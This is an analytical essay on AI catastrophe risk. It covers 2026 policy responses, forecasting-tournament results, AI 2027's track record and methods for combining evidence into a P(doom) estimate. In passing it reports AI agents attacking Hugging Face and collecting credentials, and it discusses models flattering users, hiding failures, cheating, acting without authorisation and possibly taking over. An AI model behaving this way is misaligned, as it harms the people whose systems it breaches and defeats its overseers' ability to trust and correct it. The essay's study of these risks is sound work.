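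*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most explicit account of how surprise led to caution. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His other reason for caution was the July attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, no better aligned but more capable, might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

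Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to learn from. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This matches the earlier point that research becomes more valuable close to AGI, and as Anthropic's CEO he is in a position to act on it. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree to limit the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access.

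### Promises without force

In February 2026, seven months before that essay, Anthropic had moved in the other direction, rewriting its safety policy to remove a pledge to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

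Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge counts against the idea that institutions fail because AI surprises them. Anthropic wrote the pledge for a situation it foresaw, in which models became dangerous faster than safeguards improved, and dropped it because of competition as that situation came closer. Better predictions about AI would not have prevented this, and competition between companies looks like a more important cause than surprise.

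The US government has been reluctant too. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for examining the most capable models before release. By late September, while concern about safety was still rising, the White House seemed to have reversed course, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

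On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, for dangers such as help with weapons and unauthorised access to computer systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
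- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
- A committee of independent board members oversees the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, and it doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The lawyers writing for Mondaq see some merit in this, since rules that prescribe every safeguard could quickly become obsolete. That is the best argument for a light framework when AI is hard to predict. But a government can require an audit without knowing in advance what the auditor will find.

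The argument works only if the auditors are good. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors, though her firm sells the accredited assessments she discusses. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* is harsher. It says the deal is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines, and it claims that every signatory already ran all four layers. AI Central also suspects the companies of writing rules that only they can afford to follow.

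If that description is right, the accord is weak evidence about the risk. Companies that already had the controls would have signed whether or not they meant to become more careful, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The accord could still matter later. According to its text, the measures may eventually make sense as law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making them law.

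### Since October

By early December the federal government had used its existing powers more than it had created new ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies and expects to compel documents and testimony. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, with a report due in early February 2027. Its first meeting, at the end of October, was to consider whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for harm, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Existing law has a large advantage in a fast-moving field because the government can use it without waiting for new legislation.

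By late November the United States also had a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, as Mowshowitz noted. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity experts expected mandatory screening and better-protected models together to remove most of the extra epidemic risk from more capable AI. The policy's contribution to that reduction depends on whether companies that sell DNA have to follow it.

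AI companies also took steps. Anthropic began working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would allow them in some form. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a federal law with risk assessments, mandatory tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and powers to block models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

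Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company that trained a much more capable model could use it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. If a round of self-improvement normally takes six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen it to nine, and a company would complete a third fewer rounds each year. Anthropic has adopted a trial wait of 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. On the same assumption, that would mean about 7% fewer rounds.

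Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional staff into alignment, security and related work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

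The delay is small next to the acceleration that prompted it. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would lose only the extra progress it makes in 12 weeks at the faster pace. But it chose to delay without waiting for its rivals, soon after raising $81.3 billion on the stock market, when investors had good reason to want speed. In February it had said that it would not pause without a lead. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so they are evidence of the company's present intentions but may not last.

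A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The other developers kept releasing models through November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. If alignment is much harder than he claims, the time gained by pacing may not be enough, however companies use it.

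### Gaining or losing ground

Institutions are reacting faster than they did in 2023, but AI is still outpacing them. In 2023 the main response to GPT-4 was a letter asking AI companies to pause, which they did not do. In 2026 two leading developers interrupted training, gave outsiders access and asked for binding laws. Over the same year Europe postponed its rules for high-risk AI by at least 16 months and the US government settled for promises, while Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled. Nearly all the new precautions are voluntary, so the companies can withdraw them, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge.

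The effect on a risk estimate is modest. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AGI arrives before enforceable safeguards and 10% if it arrives after them. At the start of 2026, they thought the safeguards had a 40% chance of arriving in time, which made the total risk 16%. If they think the year's events lowered that chance to 30%, they should raise the total to 17%. If they were more impressed by the companies' change of attitude, they might raise the chance to 50%, which would lower the total to 15%.

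The case for the higher figure is stronger now, because AGI seems closer and no federal law is expected soon. It would weaken if Congress gave the accord legal force, or if Anthropic reached January without the safeguards it wanted and extended its delay.

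## Should forecasters who predicted AI progress be trusted more on risk?

The forecasters who predicted AI progress more accurately also tended to expect more danger. If being right about progress makes them more credible about danger, other people should move their risk estimates towards theirs.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The best data come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They wrote their reasoning, debated it in teams and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuading others.

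*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the tournament's median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the chance that it causes a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) at 12%. The median superforecaster's estimates were 0.38% and 2.13%. Four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

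By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the 38 concerned well-known tests of AI. For those four, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

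| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

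These results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. The experts had given them an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one participant who had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to meet intelligent people who thought its recent advances were mostly hype.

### How much trust the experts gained

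Suppose someone trusted the two groups equally in 2022, giving each a 50% chance of having the better understanding of AI. If the four results since then are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 65, so by Bayes' rule even odds become 65 to 1 and trust in the experts rises to 98.5%. If the four results amount to a single event, the ratio is about 2.5 (24.6% over 9.7%), and trust rises to 72%.

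The right figure lies between these. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who underestimated that would probably have missed all of them. Once we know that the superforecasters were too low on MATH, learning that they were also too low on MMLU adds little evidence, so multiplying the ratios counts much of the same mistake several times. But answering questions about a long story is a different skill from writing an Olympiad proof, so a forecaster could have been right about one and wrong about the other.

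The table shows the groups' median estimates combined using each level of trust. In the third row, the four results count as two independent ones, which is only a guess at how much they overlap.

| Treatment of the four results | Trust in the experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 50% | 1.7% | 7% |
| One event | 72% | 2.3% | 9% |
| Two independent events | 87% | 2.6% | 11% |
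| Four independent events | 98.5% | 3.0% | 12% |

However strong the evidence, reweighting cannot raise the blend above the experts' own estimate, so someone who started with equal trust can add at most 1.3 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The blend can rise further for someone who started with little trust in the experts. With 10% trust, it starts at about 0.6% and rises to 1.0% if the results count as one event, or to 2.7% if they count as four.

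### Progress and danger are separate forecasts

The tournament has so far scored forecasts of how fast AI progresses, but not of how dangerous it will be. Skill at forecasting progress may not carry over to judging danger.

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero and not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of the questions were not about AI test scores. Someone who foresaw the progress in AI but misjudged the price of hydrogen would look only moderately accurate. Even so, reweighting the groups using four questions would require a reason to ignore the other 34.

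Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the full set of questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts were less accurate on the climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more. The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, but both expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This tendency makes forecasts more accurate when a technology advances quickly, but less accurate when it stalls.

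Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Accuracy on short-range questions is not enough to earn trust about extinction, because by that standard people should trust the trend formula most, and extending a trend in test scores gives no estimate of extinction risk.

The experts' pessimism extends beyond AI. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about 7.4 times the superforecasters' estimate. For AI the ratio is 7.9. Foreseeing the progress of language models can't explain the gap on nuclear war. Selection probably explains part of the experts' pessimism, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of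 studying it. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement.

Superforecasters can correct their mistake about progress without adopting the experts' view of the danger. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that their median estimate of extinction from AI rose from about 0.2% to 1% in that survey when they were asked to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. So a superforecaster who concludes from the test scores that AGI is certain by 2070 should still estimate the risk at about 1%, a third of the experts' estimate, which did not assume that AGI would arrive.

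Other measures of forecasting accuracy are linked to both lower and higher estimates of risk. Participants who were best at predicting what other participants would say gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe, and the institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliability. But a reader of the announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, two forecasting groups that did well in a separate contest, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

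The four AI results still deserve some weight, because a forecaster who thought AI was mostly hype probably let that belief influence their view of the danger. If someone thinks there is an even chance that skill at forecasting AI progress carries over to judging its danger, their trust in the experts should be halfway between 50% and the reweighted figure. That comes to 61% if the results count as one event and 74% if they count as four. The blended risk of extinction then rises from 1.7% to 2.0% or 2.3%, respectively.

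### What divides the worried from the sceptical

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why people who had heard each other's arguments still disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other side's views.

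Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Permanent rule by machines over a large and productive human population would not count. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4.

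The groups largely agreed that very capable AI would come. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

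The Forecasting Research Institute identifies four main disagreements:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond human ability in every field that matters
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Only the first is about progress, and it concerns a stage well beyond the tests in the tournament. As a result, the researchers found that most questions about AI's abilities separated the groups poorly. A sceptic who already thinks powerful AI is 90% likely has little reason to change their mind about the risk when AI passes another test.

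The participants and researchers came up with about 250 questions whose answers might bring the two sides closer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Answering it would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. To illustrate how informative a good question was, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a development is 20% likely. The sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4% if the development happens and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't.

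Readers commenting on the institute's summary disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance means. One thought it a strong sign that the case for AI risk is weak, because the case relies on long chains of argument that did not persuade people with good forecasting records. Another replied that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to use such arguments, while a sceptic can simply point to the past. Both points have some force, but the first is weaker in light of the accuracy report. The superforecasters had just been wrong about AI because they trusted the usual pace of change, although doing so served them better on climate technology.

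### The record of the worried forecasters

In a later survey, 421 people forecast 2025's AI progress at the start of the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored their forecasts. The group was already worried about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The table shows some of their median forecasts.

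| Question about the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk rating to "high" | 30% chance | It did |
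| Share of Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well but were worse at predicting what would follow from them. They underestimated biological risk, at least by OpenAI's rating, although the later randomised trial found no clear evidence that models from mid-2025 helped novices in the laboratory. They also expected much more public concern than there was. These are the parts of their record most relevant to danger and society's response, and the errors are not all in the same direction.

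Even among people who take the danger seriously, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is a more detailed case. It describes AI fully automating coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In 2021 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a forecast of the next five years that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, got nearly everything right. One exception was a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen, an error about AI's harms rather than its abilities.

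*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), written by two people who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on measurable quantities, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% by the middle of 2025, compared with the 85% the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, the rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

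One of the scenario's weakest results, its prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research, looks better now. The scenario predicted a speedup of 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The authors marked this as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when they wrote the scenario. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October implies a speedup of about 1.7 times, which is close to the prediction, though it covers only one company and METR's range is wide.

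This grade is hard to convert into a level of trust. The forecasters graded themselves. They had also published one detailed story without a probability for each event, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

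The grade also covers the wrong predictions for judging whether to trust AI 2027 on risk. AI 2027 became famous for its warning about misaligned AI, but its 2025 predictions on that subject were modest. It predicted that models would flatter users and sometimes hide failures, and that researchers would be unable to tell whether a model's honesty was deep or shallow. People can count cheating and unauthorised actions, as METR and OpenAI did in 2026, so a reader of the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* went too far in objecting that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. But such counts do not show whether a superintelligence would try to take over, which is the claim behind the scenario's high risk.

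Judging whether people who predicted rapid AI progress deserve more trust also requires counting those who predicted too much. If people remember only the bold predictions that came true, bold forecasters will seem more skilled than they are. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews a number of predictions that overshot. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the review marks as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it marks as false.

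### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the hardest case, because he developed many of the arguments for AI risk long before most people took them seriously, and he now thinks disaster is almost certain. Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his probability of disaster no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for years.

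Garfinkel based this on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the world by 2010. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to find a key insight and build an AI that would rewrite itself and transform the world within weeks or less. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel said he had picked these examples because they were bad, and that a full review would be more favorable to Yudkowsky.

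Garfinkel later accepted that his essay had not properly defended its conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, but he stood by the claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. One critic replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record, and that Yudkowsky's is a good reason to take his ideas seriously even if his exact probabilities are too extreme. Garfinkel answered that most people in the field already take AI risk seriously and now need to know whether the probability of catastrophe is nearer 5% or 99%.

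Garfinkel has the stronger argument about probabilities, because a forecaster can be original enough to notice a danger first and still overestimate it. But Garfinkel's clearest examples of failed predictions are about progress rather than risk, which is also the weakness of the tournament's AI questions. The nanotechnology never arrived, so nobody learned whether it would have been as deadly as Yudkowsky feared. The 2008 prediction is more relevant, since Yudkowsky's early case for disaster relied heavily on a very sudden takeoff. A forecaster who thinks gradual progress has made that takeoff less likely should discount the part of Yudkowsky's estimate that depends on it and judge his other arguments separately.

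### Questions that would test judgement about danger

The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, and many of its AI questions again concern progress. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, but it won't show who was right about the danger. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find.

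Forecasting questions would be better if they were conditional on AI reaching a certain ability. Suppose one forecaster thinks a dangerous ability is 80% likely to appear by 2028, and that models with it would have a 20% chance of causing serious unauthorised damage within a year. Another thinks the ability is 20% likely to appear by then, but that the damage would be 80% likely if it did. Both think there is a 16% chance that the ability appears and the damage follows, so a question about the damage alone can't separate them. A question that counts only if the ability appears would score their estimates of the danger, not of how soon the ability will arrive.

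The table suggests some questions of this kind. The thresholds would need careful definition, and an independent body would have to settle the answers.

| Condition | Question | Judgement it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A new model can complete week-long software projects | Does it break into an outside system without permission within a year? | How often capable models misbehave |
| A developer reports that it has trained out a serious fault | Is the fault back in its next major model? | How well alignment methods last |
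| A model matches specialists on a written test about viruses | Does it help novices significantly in a randomised laboratory trial? | Whether ability on paper leads to physical danger |
| An AI system causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Does a major government restrict the release of similar systems within a year? | How well institutions respond |

Each result would shift trust by a moderate amount. If worried forecasters gave a bad outcome a 60% chance and sceptics gave it 30%, a bad outcome would double the odds in favour of the worried group, and a good one would multiply them by four-sevenths. After three bad outcomes and two good ones, even odds would become about 2.6 to 1, if the results were independent. The tournament's four AI results provide about as much evidence when counted as one event, but these outcomes would test forecasts of risk rather than of AI progress.

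Some of the evidence has already arrived, although nobody had set up proper forecasts for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 collected access and credentials, which is close to one part of the question about copying, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations would change their minds where theoretical arguments had not, so that attack gives them more reason to raise their estimates than any test score does. The hardest of their four disagreements to test is whether an advanced AI could kill everyone. Smaller accidents and laboratory trials can only narrow the range of plausible answers, and predicting extinction would be a very different task even for forecasters who had predicted those well.

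## How can these effects be combined into one estimate?

Many people combine these arguments by listing them and then settling on a number. In the forum post *My AI vibes are shifting*, a forecaster did roughly that and admitted in a footnote, "I may be double counting here". A reader replied that it wasn't clear why the list should bring P(doom) down from 5% to 1%.

Multiplying is more explicit, but it also has problems. Suppose a forecaster starts at 15%, and a startling release convinces them that AGI is closer, that takeoff will be faster and that rivals are catching up. Multiplying by 1.3 for each gives 33%. The same method would turn a starting estimate of 50% into 110%, which is impossible.

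The three multipliers also overlap. The forecaster probably chose the first 1.3 by imagining an early AGI built by hurried companies, with little time during takeoff. In that case the first multiplier already includes the effects of the other two, and the combined estimate should be 19.5%.

### Counting one piece of news several times

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends who both say there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. Their agreement is strong evidence if each reached that view separately, but much weaker if both heard the same radio forecast. In experiments the paper reviews, most people overlooked the redundancy when sources shared their evidence.

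A single release can be evidence about dates, paradigms and rivals, so a forecaster can properly update on all three. But if the three are linked, adjusting for each as if it were separate double counts the evidence.

A forecaster who adds risk for close rivals and then adds more for the short takeoff they cause is counting the same danger twice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a commercial prize. In the model, takeoff runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It lasts 18 months when the companies race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69 months under a common limit on research, with a 4.1% chance.

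Gan also tries to divide the extra risk between the contest for the prize and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between the two risks. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65%, which implies that removing it second closes less than 40%. So the share of the extra risk that comes from the race depends on the order of removal, even in a model where every number is known. These numbers describe a scenario, with several inputs taken from the AI Futures Project, and are not estimates of the real risk.

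### Two variables in one table

The safest method is to list the possible combinations, give each a probability and a risk, and update the probabilities once for the news. The invented example below varies whether AGI arrives early or late and whether it comes from language models or by another path.

Before the news, the forecaster thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving early. They think it has an 80% chance of coming from language models if it arrives early and a 40% chance if it arrives late. After a year of surprising progress in language models, they raise the chance of early arrival to 80%, and the chance that AGI comes from language models to 90% if it arrives early and 50% if it arrives late. The chance that AGI arrives early and comes from language models therefore rises from 32% (0.4 × 0.8) to 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

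| How AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, language model | 12% | 32% | 72% |
| Early, other path | 30% | 8% | 8% |
| Late, language model | 8% | 24% | 10% |
| Late, other path | 20% | 36% | 10% |
| **Total risk** | | **15.4%** | **13.8%** |

The total risk falls, even though early arrival is 1.5 times as dangerous as late arrival on each path. The part of the risk that comes from early arrival rises from 6.2% to 11.0%. This forecaster would therefore say that the danger over the next ten years had nearly doubled, while the danger over the whole future had shrunk a little.

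Applying Bayes' rule once produces the whole change. Suppose such a year was 81% likely if AGI will come early from language models, 36% if early by another path, 15% if late from language models, and 10% otherwise. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the last column exactly.

Now suppose the forecaster treats the year as two separate pieces of news. The odds of early arrival rose sixfold, and the odds that AGI will be a language model rose about 3.6-fold, as the probability went from 56% to 82%. Applying both changes to the starting table gives 86% for early arrival and 90% for language models, both too high. The total risk comes out at 12.9%, which is too low, because the forecaster has counted some of the evidence twice. An early AGI was already likely to be a language model, so the sixfold change in the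 odds of early arrival by itself raises the probability of a language model from 56% to 72%.

### What decides the direction

The news raised the probability of early arrival by language models by 40 points, of which 14 came from late arrival by language models and 26 from late arrival by other paths. The average risk of those two late scenarios, weighted by how much probability each lost, is 15.8%. Early arrival by language models has a risk of 12%, so the total risk fell. If its risk had been above 15.8%, the total would have risen.

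The same news raises the total risk instead if language models have no safety advantage. If both paths carry a 30% risk when AGI is early and 20% when it is late, the total rises from 24% to 28%, because only the change in dates matters and early arrival is riskier. With the other figures unchanged, the news lowers the total risk only when language models carry less than about 57% of the risk of the alternatives.

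Lifland's reweighting changed only the dates, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's calculation changed only the kind of AI. A calculation that changes one variable can be correct for that variable and still be wrong about whether news that changes both raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe.

### Adding takeoff speed and rivals

Adding another variable should split the existing risks without changing their averages. Suppose the 12% risk for early language models averages over a 40% chance of a fast takeoff, which carries an 18% risk, and a 60% chance of a slow one, which carries 8%. The average is 0.4 × 18% + 0.6 × 8% = 12%. If the split risks don't average to the original figure, the forecaster has changed an earlier judgment without noticing.

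If the year's progress also raises the chance of a fast takeoff in that case from 40% to 60%, the 12% rises to 14%. The total risk is then 15.3%, almost its starting value, so a moderate change in expected takeoff speed cancels the benefit of the safer path.

The estimate can include competition between rivals in the same way. Say the 12% is an average of a 13% risk if the race is close, which is 80% likely, and an 8% risk if it isn't. News that makes a close race 90% likely raises the 12% only to 12.5%, and the total by less than half a point. When a condition is already likely, news that makes it more likely can add little to the estimate, even if the condition matters a lot.

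The number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so with four variables a forecaster needs 16 risk estimates, one for each combination, and 15 probabilities for how likely the combinations are. Pilditch and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each arrow left out reduces the number of probabilities needed. If arrival date affects the path and the closeness of the race, and only those two directly affect takeoff speed, nine probabilities are enough. To draw the diagram, the forecaster must also decide whether a close race causes a fast takeoff or merely tends to accompany it.

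Some models use a tree instead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies the probabilities along each path to disaster and adds the results. In one path, transformative AI arrives, takes over and has goals that conflict with human well-being. In another, its goals are aligned but people can't correct it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees, which show the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster, and includes interventions that might prevent it.

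Adding the probabilities of the different paths matters because a single long chain of conditions nearly always gives a low probability. Ten steps that are each 80% likely multiply to 11%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) acknowledges that its method rarely produces high probabilities for this reason, although the same method gives about 41% for transformative AGI by 2100.

Before adding anything, a forecaster should vary the number that most influences the answer, which in the example is the 12%. Raising it by one point raises the effect of the news by 0.4 points, while raising the risk of late arrival by other paths by one point lowers the effect by 0.26 points. Refining the 30% for early arrival by other paths would not help show whether the news was good or bad, because the probability of such an arrival was 8% both before and after the news.

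### How one forecaster reached 17.42%

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) works through a full estimate that shows how these problems arise in practice. The method comes from Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk. He listed 11 claims, at least one of which a person must accept to reject the case for doom. Robins merged two of them, then gave probabilities to all but one.

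| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive soon (by 2040) | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People would notice a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| People can align a superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
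| Peace follows once they have aligned it | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity | 1% | 1% |
| **Estimate from these claims alone** | **37.5%** | **42.2%** |
| **Final estimate** | **3.38%** | **17.42%** |

Of the 42.2%, 32.9 points are the risk from a misaligned AI that nobody stops, calculated by multiplying the chances that each claim other than the one about peace is false. The other 9.3 points come from futures in which AGI arrives and either doesn't try to take over or can't, but peace fails anyway.

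Three claims changed during the year. Changing only the arrival date or only the claim about moral goodness would have added 4.4 points to the 37.5%. The greater hope of stopping a misaligned AGI would have removed 3.5 points. Together, the three changes added 4.7 points, somewhat less than the sum of their separate effects.

Most of the jump from 3.38% to 17.42% came from the adjustments applied after the initial calculation. In the earlier version, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) multiplied his initial result by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried too. A reader pointed out that the product of these factors is 0.09, so the estimate could never have exceeded 9%. Robins soon revised the 2.76% to 3.38% after a study by Anthropic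 made him doubt that AI would be aligned by default.

Robins applied Bayes factors to a probability, but they apply to odds. Applied to odds, the same factors would have turned 37.5% into 5.1%. Before doing the calculation, he also already believed that the answer lay between 1% and 5%. In Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a recorded debate, he said that his intuition had already allowed for these factors. That may be true, but adjustments that return the number he started with are weak confirmation of that number.

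In 2026 Robins called this approach completely wrong. He dropped the factors for past predictions and for insiders, partly because so many insiders had since raised the alarm. For the superforecasters he took a weighted average. Their median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and he gave that figure a weight of 60% and his own 42.22% a weight of 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

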